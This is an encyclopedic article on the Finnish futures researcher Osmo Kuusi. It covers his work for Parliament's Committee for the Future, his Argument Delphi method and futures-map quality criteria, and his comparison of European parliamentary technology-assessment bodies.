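# Osmo Kuusi: Finnish futures researcher and technology-assessment adviser to Parliament

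## Kuusi's career and the institutions he worked for

Osmo Kuusi is a Finnish futures researcher who served from 1999 to 2011 as permanent expert to the Committee for the Future, the Finnish Parliament's committee for long-term questions. He also worked at the Government Institute for Economic Research (VATT) in Helsinki and at the Finland Futures Research Centre in Turku. He has written about what it means to be an expert on the future, designed an interview method based on his answer, and later helped to survey coming technologies, including artificial intelligence.

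Futures researchers study what could happen over the coming decades, usually as several alternative paths instead of one forecast. Foresight is organised futures research done to guide present decisions, and technology foresight applies it to coming technologies. The related field of technology assessment studies how a technology, such as gene-modified crops or stem cells, is likely to affect society, also to inform decisions.

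Jyrki Kasvi, the member of Parliament responsible for technology assessment on the Committee, gave one reason for a parliament to have an adviser like Kuusi in a foreword to Kuusi's *Technology Assessment* (2005). Kasvi wrote that parliaments deal with the politics of the day and mostly notice what a technology brings when it is too late to change its direction. Finns had used mobile phones and e-mail daily for more than ten years before a bill on data security in electronic communication reached Parliament. In the meantime, telephone operators were not sure that the law allowed them to block viruses and spam. A parliamentary working group had given a constitutional reason in 1995. Members must supervise the government, so they need their own knowledge when ministers bring them bills and budgets.

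### Technology studies, 1987–1999

Kuusi's oldest work in the bibliography of that 2005 report is "From Service to Self-Service" (title translated), a 1987 publication about the network services that homes would use in 2010. The Economic Planning Centre, a state planning body, published it. Kuusi then wrote two technology studies for VATT, an institute that does economic research for the Finnish government. The first, from 1991, covered new biotechnology, and the second, from 1994, covered materials.

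In his doctoral dissertation, he returns to all three subjects and describes the studies as Delphi studies. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute that grew out of military research, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s. The organiser sends a panel of experts a set of questions, such as when a certain device will reach ordinary households and how much it will matter. The experts answer separately, without meeting. The organiser then sends all the answers back to the panel without names, and everyone answers again, free to change their answers. Because the answers are anonymous, an expert's rank or forcefulness has less influence than it would in a meeting. The organiser may repeat the round several times and, in the ordinary version of the method, usually hopes the answers will converge.

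VATT published the dissertation, *Expertise in the Future Use of Generic Technologies* (1999), as number 59 in its series of research reports. Generic technologies have uses in many fields, such as computing or biotechnology. Large national foresight studies using the Delphi method had multiplied in the 1990s, and Kuusi critically examined the Japanese, German, British and Austrian ones before setting out his own variant, the Argument Delphi. The published abstract does not mention a university, so it is unclear which one granted the doctorate. His earlier education is also unclear, because the University of Turku's profile page, *Osmo Kuusi*, lists publications but no degrees.

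He also holds the unsalaried title of docent, which Finnish universities grant to scholars with a doctorate whom they consider qualified to teach independently. Kuusi already appears as "Docent" in the 2005 report, but without a university or a year of appointment.

By the end of the 1990s Kuusi was also working on innovation policy. In 1999 Sitra, the Finnish innovation fund that answers to Parliament, published *Transformation Towards a Learning Economy*, which Schienstock and Kuusi edited. The book is about how Finnish companies and the institutions around them would have to change once the ability to learn and innovate had become the key factor in global competition. Within months of the end of 1999, Sitra was paying Kuusi's salary.

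### The Committee for the Future

Parliament took a long time to approve the Committee for the Future, which Kuusi later joined. The committee's end-of-term review, *Tulevaisuusvaliokunnan 2007–2011 yhteenvetoa ja arviointia* (2011), traces its origins to 1986, when 133 members of Parliament, researchers and journalists petitioned the country's leaders about the lack of long-term planning. A year later, 136 members put a written question to the government. Prime Minister Kalevi Sorsa replied that no parliament was known to have a research unit of this kind.

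The recession of the early 1990s increased support in Parliament for long-term planning. In 1992, a member's bill that would have obliged every new government to submit a plan for the long-term future drew a record 167 signatures from the 200 members. The Constitutional Law Committee did not support changing the constitution for this purpose but agreed that Parliament should debate the long term on the basis of a government report. On 22 October 1993, Parliament set up a temporary committee to handle the report.

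After the 1995 election Parliament did not reappoint the committee, partly because some members opposed it. Parliament revived it in February 1996 with the new task of starting technology assessment in Parliament. On 10 December 1999 the plenary voted 96 to 73 to make it permanent from 2000, against the position of the Constitutional Law Committee. Kuusi began working with the revived committee at about the same time.

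Seventeen members of Parliament sit on the Committee. Its formal duties are to draft Parliament's response to the government's report on the future, to give other committees its opinion on request, to study long-term questions and the methods for researching them, and to assess the social effects of technology. It does not prepare legislation, which was the main objection to it in 1999. Opponents thought its members would not be doing the job voters had elected them to do, though hardly anybody in the debate called the Committee unnecessary. Defenders reasonably reply that members have little real power over bills that a majority government has already agreed, but can take the initiative on long-term questions.

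The Committee is unusual internationally because its politicians do much of the work. Most other parliaments commission assessments from independent research institutes, and the politicians oversee and approve them. In Finland the members choose the subjects, lead the steering groups and debate the conclusions, so they need help from someone who knows how to run a study. The Committee normally meets twice a week, for an hour or two each time.

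### The terms of the post

Parliament's 1995 working group originally wanted an outside research institute to carry out the technology assessments, and the background report it had ordered recommended the technology studies unit of VTT, the state technical research centre. In April 1996, Sitra argued for a lighter arrangement, a coordinating body that would bring together the best experts for each project instead of doing the research with its own staff. Sitra's model was adopted, but nobody ever chose the coordinator. Kuusi writes that the job fell in practice to the Committee's secretariat, especially to the researcher Ulrica Gabrielsson and, from the end of 1999, to himself.

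In a statement to the Committee, Kuusi (2022) gives 1999–2011 as his years as permanent expert, and the Parliament of Finland listed the same years beside his name in a 2022 collection of questions about the future. "Permanent expert" was a role, and his employer was not always the same. At Parliament's request, Sitra hired him for 2000 as a scientific expert in assessment work, then extended his contract through 2001 and again until the end of April 2003. From the end of 2003 he was responsible for the Committee's assessment of the future of Finnish health care. The 2005 report does not identify his employer for the months in between or who paid him for the health-care project, although the e-mail address he gave in it was at VATT. By the end of his time in the role, Olli Hietanen was also a permanent expert.

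His task for 1999–2003 was to write statements on which methods and people would suit each assessment, and to take part in the projects in other ways, such as sitting on their steering groups. He issued a written statement on every assessment project from 1999 on, played an active part in most of them, and wrote or co-wrote the final reports of some. He also drafted the Committee's own statements on the projects.

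Kuusi had a lot of influence for one adviser, because he could recommend the method for a study, help write it and then prepare the Committee's opinion of it. This arrangement is understandable given how small the secretariat was, but it left little room for an independent check. Kuusi himself counted the lack of scientific quality control among the main weaknesses of the Finnish system.

As part of the post, Kuusi also attended the 2001 and 2002 directors' meetings of the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), which links the bodies that assess technology for parliaments. He was largely responsible for the thematic part of the meeting that the Finnish Parliament hosted in 2001. In the second half of 2002 he visited five of the member units to compare their practice with Finland's, and this comparison became the subject of the 2005 report.

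### VATT and the last years with the Committee

Kuusi continued to do research at VATT while he advised Parliament. In *Skenaariotarpeiden kartoitus päätöksenteon näkökulmasta*, a survey for the Ministry of Agriculture and Forestry, Kuusi, Perrels and Tuovinen (2008) studied what kinds of scenario Finnish decision-makers needed to plan for climate change. They reviewed existing scenarios and found that the quantitative ones for Finnish society typically contained a single baseline, a path on which recent trends more or less continue. They then sent a questionnaire to 325 organisations. About 70 percent of respondents thought two to four baselines would be a better starting point, and only about 15 percent supported relying on one. This agreed with what Kuusi had been telling Parliament, which was to prepare for several futures at once. Only 59 completed forms came back, so the percentages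 are rough, and people with no use for scenarios probably didn't reply.

The Committee was short of money by then. Sitra's support had ended, and for 2011 the Committee had 73,000 euros for research, printing and translation, plus 5,000 euros a month for a special expert's fee. Its 2011 review includes a memorandum on reforming the Committee, which Kuusi compiled with Hietanen and Paula Tiihonen, the Committee's secretary since 1993. The three worried more about members losing interest than about the budget alone. They wrote that able and ambitious politicians want influence and will drift away if they feel they have none or are learning nothing.

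Kuusi signed a separate proposal in the same volume. He argued that Finland spent heavily on research and development but since 2000 had produced few innovations that created jobs at home. He partly blamed the way universities rewarded researchers, which encouraged them to focus on convincing their peers in English and did little to make science useful to society. He proposed a minister for science, innovation and the future, and a government report on how Finns would find work in 2030. The Committee would then have had two counterparts in the government, the prime minister and the new minister. This is hard to reconcile with the joint memorandum a few pages earlier, where Kuusi and his two colleagues call the prime minister the only right counterpart.

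Kuusi encouraged members of the Committee to deepen their views of the future by writing doctoral dissertations, and he promised to supervise them. He writes that this led to a conflict with the Committee's leadership in the 2007–2011 term, but he does not name anyone involved or explain what the leadership objected to or how the conflict ended.

The 2011 memorandum, the obvious place to look for another account of the dispute, does not mention it. It recommends thorough training in futures methods for new members and closer ties with universities, which is broadly in the spirit of Kuusi's offer. But Kuusi and the Committee's secretary were two of its three authors, and colleagues rarely air a disagreement in a joint paper of this kind. With only Kuusi's half-sentence to go on, one can't judge who had the better case.

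Supervising theses was a normal part of Kuusi's academic work. Korhonen-Yrjänheikki's (2011) Aalto University dissertation, *Future of the Finnish Engineering Education*, lists him as its instructor, who guides the work alongside the supervising professor. She used his Argument Delphi as one of her methods and thanked him for discussions of futures research that she called "crucial for this study".

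### Turku and the years after Parliament

The Finland Futures Research Centre was founded in 1992 and first belonged to the Turku School of Economics. It is now part of the University of Turku. By 2011 it was the largest futures research unit in Finland and had a national assignment from the Ministry of Education and Culture to develop the country's foresight system. It is uncertain when Kuusi joined the centre and in what post. His University of Turku page lists publications from 2014 to 2022 but no dates of employment.

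The earliest of Kuusi's listed publications, written with Johanna Mantere, evaluates whether the results of development projects with money from the European Social Fund had lasted. In 2015 he published on the "futures map", his term for a structured picture of the possible futures that matter to a decision, and on how to judge the quality of futures research. In 2016 he helped edit a special issue of the journal *Futures* on metaphors. From 2019 more of the publications are about technology, including a European report on 100 possible breakthroughs and several papers on digital twins, which are computer models that mirror a real object or process.

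In 2022 he published an article on his technology foresight method, another on scenarios for artificial intelligence, and a chapter with Veli Virmajoki on the philosophical foundations of futures research. The Committee also invited him back as an expert that spring. Parliamentary committees for the future from several countries were preparing to work together, and in his statement of 10 May Kuusi suggested that they discuss how to keep a sitting government from seeing such a committee as a rival, which research methods suit politicians of different parties, and how the committees could defend pluralist democracy. He offered to speak in the session on methods. The Turku list has nothing later than 2022, and it is unclear whether he has published or advised since then.

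## Expertise about the future and the Argument Delphi method

In his 1999 dissertation, Kuusi asked what expertise about the future means. Patients can judge a doctor by results, but nobody can yet check a claim about the year 2040. He dealt with generic technologies, whose many uses make the question harder. A chemist who understands a new material may know little about the builders or surgeons who could use it, and they may never have heard of the material.

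### Knowledge of what has not happened

Kuusi later explained his approach in *Quality Criteria for Scientific Futures Research* (2015), written with two German futures researchers, Kerstin Cuhls and Karlheinz Steinmüller. They start from the usual definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Since nobody can establish whether a claim about the future is true before its time comes, we can only judge how well someone justifies it. An expert on the future is therefore someone who can give good reasons and defend them against criticism.

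The reasons can concern either nature, such as how a material behaves under heat, or what people will choose to do. The second kind is less reliable, because people who hear a prediction about themselves can decide to prove it wrong. Kuusi therefore put learning at the centre of his theory. He wanted futures research to help people change their behaviour, whereas many social scientists look for stable patterns in it.

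In his 2005 report to Parliament, Kuusi borrows the term "strong prospective trend" for a trend that has strong statistical support and that the relevant experts or stakeholders also expect to continue. Past statistics are not enough on their own because a trend may be about to break. People who work with a technology may notice this before it appears in any data, often through tacit knowledge they have never written down.

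Experts do not always say what they believe. Kuusi calls the way they share or withhold their beliefs their "information policy". For example, a company's engineer might keep quiet about a promising product, and a scientist applying for a grant might exaggerate a product's promise. The people who will live with a technology have expertise too. Kuusi and his co-authors assume that people are the best experts on their own "genuine interests", by which Kuusi means interests they will not later regret having followed.

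Kuusi called his overall framework the "general theory of consistency" and offered it as a foundation for futures studies, particularly technology Delphi studies. The dissertation's abstract names the theory but does not define it. In his later work, he mainly kept the emphasis on learning and the ideas of information policy and genuine interests.

### Epistemic utility

Kuusi used this framework to criticise the big national Delphi surveys of the 1990s. He examined their results using "epistemic utility", a measure he adapted from the concept of utility in investment theory.

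In *Argumentative Delphi Surveys* (2023), Kerstin Cuhls describes a weakness of large surveys that helps explain why someone might want such a measure. From the 1970s to the 2010s, organisers mostly collected numbers, showed participants the percentages or averages from the previous round, and had them tick boxes again. Organisers often received comments too but rarely published the arguments in them, so readers could learn that experts thought an invention important but not why.

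Epistemic utility, as Kuusi summarised it in 2005, is the product of four factors:

epistemic utility = I × R × F × V

I is impact, the measurable change a proposed innovation would bring. R is relevance, how much that change matters to the people concerned. F is feasibility, which depends on whether there are enough resources to carry out the proposal. V is validity, whether the claims about the other three are true.

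Most scoring systems add the factors. Multiplying them can rank proposals differently, because a low score on one factor lowers the whole product and a zero reduces it to zero. Suppose one proposal scores 0.9 out of 1 for impact, relevance and feasibility but only 0.1 for validity, because the evidence for it is poor, and another scores 0.6 on all four. The first has the higher average, 0.7 against 0.6, but the second has the higher product, about 0.13 against 0.07.

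The formula is a sensible guard against exciting but unsupported ideas. The numbers are hard to find, however, because nobody can observe validity in advance. Kuusi said only that the product "roughly" describes usefulness, and he advised using fairly simple models whose results the people involved can trace to their origin. The formula is better as a checklist than as a way to rank proposals with similar scores.

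### How an Argument Delphi works

Kuusi developed the Argument Delphi in his three technology studies of 1987 to 1994. He based it on the Policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi method that the American researcher Murray Turoff designed to bring out opposing views on a policy.

The organisers first choose 25 to 40 panellists. Kuusi compares this to appointing a special committee, where there must be a good reason to include each person and the members' knowledge should fit together. In his later genome study, he asked the people nominating panellists to include someone who disagreed with them on as many issues as possible.

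In the first round, the organisers interview each panellist for two to four hours on broad questions, whereas an ordinary Delphi would start with a questionnaire. Kuusi favours long interviews because they motivate panellists to argue in detail and show the interviewer how each one makes sense of the subject. They may also bring up "weak signals", early hints of change that a questionnaire would miss because nobody knew to ask about them. A panellist can write a text instead of giving an interview.

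The organisers then turn the interviews into theses or scenarios, each accompanied by the panellists' anonymous arguments for and against it. In the second round, the panel responds by post or e-mail. Panellists can answer with a number or a yes or no, but the organisers mainly want more written arguments.

The third round is a meeting, which Kuusi uses only to interpret the results of the second round, because people behave differently face to face. The final report relies mostly on the written round.

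Kuusi contrasts this approach with the traditional search for consensus. The Argument Delphi is meant to produce several possible futures, with the reasoning behind each. The contrast is real but slightly overstated. Cuhls points out that some Delphi organisers seek consensus while others only check whether it exists. The first surveys at RAND also let experts give arguments, although the organisers mostly thought that including them would disrupt the search for agreement. Kuusi's main changes were to put the arguments first and to collect them in long interviews.

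The Argument Delphi also differs from the consensus conference, which the Danish Board of Technology, Denmark's technology-assessment body, has held since 1987. The organisers choose 10 to 16 ordinary citizens who answered newspaper advertisements, partly for their lack of knowledge of the field. After two training weekends, the citizens question experts in public and write a report on how far they can agree. The experts may correct only factual errors in the report. Kuusi's experts, by contrast, stay anonymous and leave the writing to the organisers.

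### The Energy 2010 panel

The Committee for the Future tried the method on nuclear power, one of the most divisive subjects in Finnish politics. Its Energy 2010 project compared the health effects of expanding nuclear power with those of burning fuel. Kuusi was responsible for the procedure. A steering group that included members of Parliament defined the problem after hearing experts in person.

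The first round had two parts. Three specialists in radiation and three in fine particles from combustion gave short written answers to 19 theses. One thesis was that the most significant health effects of nuclear power were those of the final disposal of spent fuel, because nobody had solved that problem. Four specialists disagreed. One of them thought the technical problem was already solved and the rest was up to politicians. A fifth found it hard to take a position, because engineers could not test their solutions over a realistic period and the risks, though extremely small, involved "a time span exceeding the human perspective". The sixth did not comment.

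The organisers then put the theses and the specialists' anonymous answers to 16 members of Parliament in interviews and to 20 other people by e-mail. They sorted the answers by group and merged each group's arguments on each side into one short text. In the second round, they asked panellists mainly to check the text for their own group and side, but panellists could comment on any of the others. The final result for the thesis on disposal was as follows.

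| Group | Agreed | Disagreed | Merged arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers (6) | 0 | 5 | Disagreed: several layers of protection solve the problem at least as well as other industries solve theirs, but disposal is a major ethical problem |
| Energy producers, distributors and large users (9) | 1 | 6 | Agreed: more international development work is needed. Disagreed: storage is technically solved and exceeds safety requirements |
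| Members of Parliament (16) | 3 | 12 | Agreed: transport, moving bedrock, groundwater, ice ages and human malice are all threats. Disagreed: Finnish bedrock is safe, the real danger is in Russia, and fossil fuels leave a greater burden |
| Stakeholders who influence public opinion (5) | 0 | 4 | Disagreed: the most significant health effects of nuclear power are not related to disposal |

In total, four agreed and 27 disagreed. Kuusi's published table leaves out the other five, who took no clear position.

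The thesis makes two claims at once, so the count is less decisive than it looks. A person could believe that the waste problem is unsolved and still think that mining or reactor accidents do more harm to health. The four stakeholders who disagreed rejected only the claim about health effects, and the five researchers who disagreed still called disposal a major ethical problem. We therefore can't conclude that 27 people considered the waste problem solved. The arguments make this clear, which shows why they are worth collecting and why the counts should be read with caution.

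The panel was not a sample of public opinion either. Nine of the 20 outsiders came from energy companies or large energy users. This mix is reasonable for collecting arguments, but it makes the totals hard to interpret.

Kuusi writes that the Committee took the result into account. It did not specifically mention disposal among the most significant problems of nuclear power in its final statement. If the Committee relied on the count, it concluded more from it than the wording of the thesis supported. The organisers made no recommendations because the subject was so controversial.

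### The dispute over anonymity

Some members of Parliament found the procedure manipulative and preferred the normal practice, in which a committee hears experts in person or receives signed statements. Kuusi wrote that in the autumn of 2001 the project came close to destroying the credibility of Parliament's technology assessment.

His case for anonymity, largely taken from Turoff, is based on how people behave in face-to-face meetings. Besides deferring to rank, many wait to see what the majority thinks. People find it hard to give up positions they have taken in public, and they keep odd ideas to themselves for fear of looking foolish. Listeners may also dismiss an idea because it comes from the wrong school of thought, or punish a speaker for disclosing something confidential.

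Kuusi also lists drawbacks of anonymity. Readers can't tell what an unnamed speaker really stands for, or whether the speaker recently said the opposite in public. People can spread baseless or self-serving claims without fear of getting caught. Colleagues may blame the wrong person for an unpopular opinion. Someone who leaks a secret goes unpunished, which Kuusi lists as both an advantage and a drawback.

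The case against anonymity is stronger in Parliament than in a research project. Voters need to know what their representatives support, and members, who usually can't verify an expert's claims themselves, need the expert's name to judge how reliable the claims are. Kuusi accepts both points. He does not explain exactly what the members meant by "manipulative", but the procedure could have felt that way because the organisers chose the theses and merged the answers, and a member who read the result could not ask anyone what they had meant. In the later genome study, the organisers deliberately sharpened the disagreements to provoke comments, which they could do because the opinions were anonymous.

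The anonymity was also rather weak. Only one person from the energy group agreed with the thesis on disposal, and was therefore the only one in that box of the table. Merging the arguments did not hide this person's answers, and colleagues in a small industry could probably guess who it was.

On 24 November 2001, the Committee decided that "oral expert hearings must be preserved as the primary hearing method," though it also wanted to develop additional methods, such as written hearings, and to clarify the advantages and disadvantages of each. Kuusi's own compromise was to name undisputed experts, such as the six specialists, and to keep others anonymous only during the comment rounds if they did not object to being named afterwards. This seems right to me for ideas that are new or likely to divide experts, but it would not have helped the members of Parliament on the panel, who answer to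 voters for what they say at any stage.

The Committee soon returned to the subject in the usual way, by hearing experts. In January 2002 the government approved in principle an application to build a new nuclear reactor, and Parliament asked the Committee for its opinion. That opinion, *Framtidsutskottets utlåtande 1/2002 rd* (2002), opens with the names of the experts the Committee had heard, including a research director from VTT and the director of the Finland Futures Research Centre.

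### Later use of the method

The economics index IDEAS lists 22 later works that cite Kuusi's dissertation. Many are Delphi studies on subjects such as Finnish wind power, sawmills and Italian gas storage, and one is a French article about the "Delphi argumentaire". The list shows that the dissertation was cited well beyond technology assessment, though a citation does not prove that the researchers used his version of the method.

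Organisers can now also collect arguments from far larger groups. Cuhls describes an online form, first tried in Romania and later used in a large foresight project for the European Commission, in which each thesis comes with two or three starting arguments. Participants give an estimate and must pick an argument from the list or add one. The software ranks the arguments by votes and updates the list for later participants. Organisers no longer have to do all the interviews and merge the answers by hand, as Kuusi's method requires. But they lose the long interview, and Cuhls warns that arguments shown to later participants can themselves become dominant opinions, which the Delphi method was meant to prevent. Readers may also lack the time and patience for large numbers of arguments.

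### The futures map and its quality criteria

If the aim is no longer agreement, organisers need another way to assess a study's quality. Kuusi proposes judging the whole "futures map", including the paths that connect its possible futures with the present. Each future's position on the map shows when it might happen and how desirable the map's users find it. A scenario is one path across the map. Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller count a future as possible only if some chain of causes connects it with present evidence, even if that evidence is just a weak signal.

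They distinguish between a well-organised research process and a good map, and propose six criteria for the map. Kuusi first presented these at a seminar in Helsinki in 2011. Each criterion compares two maps on the same subject, made for the same users and equal in other respects. The better map is the one that

1. contains more possible futures that could matter to its users,
2. is better at picking out the futures that matter most,
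3. has scenarios that fit more of the relevant facts about causes,
4. explains more of those facts per scenario,
5. makes sense to more of its users, and
6. gives those users a deeper understanding.

Weather forecasting illustrates the two criteria about facts. In the 1950s, forecasters had to allow for many possible kinds of weather over the next few days. With more data and better models, they can now explain more with fewer scenarios.

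The three researchers admit that the criteria can conflict. Adding futures makes a map wider but usually lowers the number of facts explained per scenario. A simple map reaches more people but may leave out complications they later wish they had known about. Wide and deep understanding also conflict if some users can profit from the ignorance of others. A company may not want its competitors to understand its map at all. That would be hard for a parliament to defend, so a committee using the criteria would first have to decide whether its users are its own members or the public.

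Kuusi and his co-authors also scored eight methods from 0 to 6 on each criterion, though they called the scores "very questionable and subjective". Kuusi's own method, the Argument Delphi, scores highest of the eight for covering past facts, with 6, and gets 5 for the range of futures it finds. It gets only 3 for picking out the most relevant futures and 3 for being understood by many people, compared with 5 and 4 for the ordinary Delphi. The low score for wide understanding fits what happened with Energy 2010, which only professional futures journals discussed.

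After comments from colleagues, the three researchers revised the criteria later the same year in *The futures Map and its quality criteria* (2015). By then, a conference in Turku had held a session on the subject, which led to a collection of articles.

An older objection comes from Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers. He argued that futures research can't be a science because two groups with different values could use the same methods on the same subject and get different results. Kuusi and his co-authors reply that this objection makes little sense once the users of the map are specified. I think this answers only half of it. Specifying the users settles whose values decide what is desirable, but two research teams working for the same users could still choose different experts and merge their arguments differently.

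Shala (2015), in *Discussing the socio-epistemic underpinning of foresight quality criteria*, raises the more basic problem of how to tell whether the criteria themselves are scientifically valid. She suggests grounding them in social epistemology, the study of how people produce and test knowledge together. The question was still open when Gerhold and Schuell (2018), in *Standards and Quality Criteria for Futures Research*, presented a separate German set of standards.

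One partial test would be to check which of the futures described in old studies came about. Kuusi's 1987 study, which looked ahead to 2010, is an obvious candidate. None of the six criteria requires this.

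## How a parliament should assess technology

Kuusi's methods needed an organisation to run them, and he thought Finland's was too weak. He argued this in his report on the five foreign bodies he visited in 2002. The report first came out in Finnish in 2003 or 2004 (he has given both years).

The five bodies differ in how close they are to politics. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs the German office, TAB, on five-year contracts from the Bundestag, the federal parliament. Austria's ITA belongs to the Academy of Sciences and has weak links with members of parliament. The Danish Board of Technology and Switzerland's TA-Swiss treat politicians as one interested group among several and also involve ordinary citizens. POST, the British Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, serves only Parliament and mostly writes briefing notes of two to eight pages.

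### The choices every such body faces

Kuusi lists ten choices facing a parliament's technology-assessment body. It can write short reports on narrow subjects or long ones on broad subjects, answer urgent questions quickly or hard ones slowly, and collect existing knowledge or look for new ways of seeing a problem. It can look mainly for threats or mainly for opportunities. It has to decide how far members of parliament will take part and come to regard the findings as their own, how to keep the work scientifically sound and politically neutral, and how to learn from earlier projects. The last three choices are how much to bring members together with scientists, with the civil servants who prepare policy, and with the public.

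Some of his results were as follows.

| Body | Usual length of a project | Check on scientific quality | Emphasis, according to Kuusi | Emphasis, according to the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, TAB | About 30 months | Scientific director of the institute that runs it | Mainly threats | Both |
| Austria, ITA | About 18 months | Its own researchers and members of the Academy | Even | Both |
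| TA-Swiss | About 24 months for studies | A panel of experts for each project | Mainly threats | Somewhat more on threats |
| Danish Board of Technology | 4–18 months for wider projects | Openness, public debate and opposing experts | Slightly more on threats | Both |
| United Kingdom, POST | 1–3 months for notes, up to a year for longer reports | The office itself, with outside reviewers for drafts | Even | Both |
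| Finland, Committee for the Future | About 18 months | No clear practice | Somewhat more on opportunities | Somewhat more on opportunities |

The Finnish row needs some caution because Kuusi was largely assessing his own work. He had played some part in all seven Finnish projects of 1999–2003, and the interviewees he names all worked for the foreign bodies. He still criticised the missing quality check, and complained that the Committee's web pages were poor and hard to find and that the press took little interest in most of its assessments.

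TAB's representative rejected Kuusi's view that the office dwelt on threats, but accepted that this was a matter of interpretation, and Kuusi did not change his mind. His main evidence was TAB's work on gene technology, especially a study of genetic testing that warned, in italics, about growing and uncontrolled misuse of the tests. He added that the Bundestag members who defined the office's task had not wanted it to issue early warnings about risks. But a few reports on one disputed technology can't show whether the office dwelt on threats overall, and Kuusi gives no count across its other subjects. A parliament may also have good reason to prefer assessors who emphasise threats, because companies selling a technology will advertise its benefits anyway.

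Kuusi thought Finland leaned towards opportunities partly because the Committee studied the future so broadly. The starting point of its studies probably mattered too, since researchers who begin by looking for solutions will tend to find opportunities. Kuusi distinguishes assessments that start from a technology and examine how it might affect society from those that start from a social problem and look for technologies that could help. The Committee took the second approach in its study of technology for old people, for example, by looking for what would help them live independently at home.

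Miettinen, Eela and Rask (1999) offer a less flattering explanation in *The Emergence and Institutionalisation of Technology Assessment in Finland*. They argue that assessment had become a tool of the national programme to turn Finland into an information society. Their clearest example is a study of computers in schools. Sitra, the main architect of the information-society strategy, paid for and managed the study, which then recommended following the strategy more strictly.

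### What Finland paid

The Finnish Parliament spent about €130,000 a year on technology assessment, and Sitra provided help worth about another €73,000. The Bundestag granted €2,045,000 for 2002, half for TAB itself and half for outside experts. Including Sitra's help, Finland spent about a tenth as much as Germany. Kuusi estimated that each Finnish project cost roughly a quarter as much as a German one.

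Germany has about sixteen times as many people as Finland, but a study of stem cells is not cheaper in a smaller country. Denmark is a fairer comparison because its population is close to Finland's, and its Board received about €1.7 million a year. POST operated on about €300,000 in 2000 by concentrating on short notes that its own staff wrote.

POST's model was the only one Finland could come close to affording, but Kuusi did not want to copy it on a small budget. He warned that without enough money, parliamentary assessment would remain like the work of an information officer in a parliamentary library. That work is useful to members, he wrote, but researchers and the media hardly value it, and it does not attract people with a serious interest in assessment. His own findings on POST partly contradict this, because several of its reports received extensive publicity and he judged its relations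 with members to be excellent.

### Members of Parliament as assessors

Kuusi considered the members' participation the special strength of the Finnish system. Members who help with a study are more likely to accept its findings as their own and use them. In Austria, by contrast, an ITA researcher told him that taking part in assessments could harm a politician's place on the party's candidate list.

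The study of technology for old people shows how participation could work. Members of the Committee scored 15 criteria from 0 (unnecessary) to 5 (of central importance). The criterion with the highest average, 4.5, was whether a technology would encourage good contact among old people and between generations. Whether it would pay off for the municipal economy averaged 3.2.

The researchers then built scenarios with a futures table, a grid that lists the factors likely to shape the future and several ways each could develop. Their table had 11 factors, such as economic growth, immigration and the baby boomers' retirement age, with three possible developments for each. Choosing one development for each factor outlines a scenario. In the scenario closest to the trends of 2001, the economy grows by 2–3 percent a year, and the baby boomers retire early, exhausted and unwilling to look after their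 relatives. Public services then invest heavily in technology to make up for the shortage of carers.

The Committee concluded from this that more technology is not always the answer. Kuusi wrote that the best technology policy for the elderly would be to help the baby boomers keep working longer. The members' scores also narrowed the study to scenarios that concentrated on contact between generations and paid little attention to municipal budgets. The members made this political choice before the main analysis.

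Kuusi wrote that the lack of checks on quality and neutrality might be "a moderate price to pay" for the members' participation, but he also called it a "time bomb" that could instantly ruin the credibility of all the Committee's assessments. He thought the Energy 2010 project had nearly done so. The Germans tried to avoid this problem by keeping TAB at some distance from the Bundestag, partly so that party politics would not affect TAB's hiring.

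A parliament may not have to choose between participation and neutrality. POST's board, made up mainly of members of Parliament, selected the subjects and discussed the results, while outside reviewers read the drafts. Kuusi thought POST had kept its independence. The Committee could have adopted outside review without excluding its members, at far lower cost than a new institute.

Kasvi, the member who wrote the report's preface, is less worried about neutrality. He says members can't be objective in choosing subjects and drawing conclusions, and calls this "a particular strength of the Finnish assessment approach". He argues that politicians are good at recognising the political issues in a technology and looking at them from different sides.

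Kasvi's condition is that the results must show this variety of opinion, because otherwise the Committee might present one party's view as the only truth. He also warns against decision-makers' pet schemes and sees "clear indications" of them in recent years. Meanwhile, the Committee had done little on how communication technology was changing work, although about 22 percent of the workforce worked from home, on the move or in similar ways. His defence of partisan assessors is reasonable when they disagree with each other, but it does not address subjects they all overlook.

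Kasvi saw the absence of citizens as the biggest weakness and thought the Committee had a lot to learn from Denmark's consensus conferences of ordinary citizens. Kuusi generally agreed and wanted Finland to try the method. But he wrote that members of Parliament have a much better claim to represent the people than a small panel of volunteers, though they seldom have time for such conferences. He also thought the search for consensus makes a panel conservative, so it gives more weight to dangers and familiar practices than to opportunities.

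Miettinen and two colleagues had made the same criticism as Kasvi several years earlier. They report that the working group that planned the Finnish system in 1995 visited TAB but was not interested in visiting the Danish or Dutch institutions, which put more emphasis on public debate. The main promoters of assessment in Finland had backgrounds in engineering, and trade unions and voluntary organisations showed no interest. They warned that Finnish assessment, which had no permanent staff, risked remaining a "small scale and amateur enterprise".

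Their account is independent of Kuusi's, but they too had an interest in the matter. Miettinen had written the background report that recommended VTT for the work, and Eela and Rask worked in the VTT unit that the report proposed.

### The genome and stem cell project

Kuusi's fullest example is the assessment of human genome and stem cell research that he led from 2002 to 2003, assisted by Professor Martti Parvinen of the University of Turku. An earlier TAB study and Kuusi's interviews at the US National Institutes of Health helped shape the questions. Members of Parliament sat on the steering group and visited research institutes in Heidelberg, but they did not join the expert panel. The subject required specialist knowledge, and members had objected to the interviews in Energy 2010.

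The project used the Argument Delphi. To form the panel, Kuusi relied on four selectors, one each for genome research, stem cell research, ethics, and the economics and business of the field. Each named five experts who together covered the range of opinion in Finland, including, if possible, someone who disagreed with the selector. This was a sensible precaution, since experts often suggest people who think as they do.

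Kuusi reports interviews of two to three hours with all the selectors and nominees, 26 people in total. Four selectors with five nominees each would make 24, and he does not explain the other two. Five more people joined the panel without a nomination.

The interviews covered six areas:

- whether Finland needed an extensive analysis of its people's genomes
- whether Finnish experts could make use of such knowledge
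- the principles that should govern genetic testing
- what stem cell research could offer
- the ethical problems of stem cell research
- whether Finland would benefit from its investment in both fields

Kuusi divided these areas into 33 specific issues. A typical interview dealt with three or four of the areas. The experts gave their positions and rated how important each issue was, in general and for Parliament.

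In the second round, 27 panellists wrote about 50 pages of comments on a 60-page report of the first. This round concentrated on what Parliament should do, above all on whether to set up a national gene information centre, which Kuusi also calls a gene bank. The project was more cautious about stem cells, expecting no important applications until after 2015, and concluded that the field needed money for basic research.

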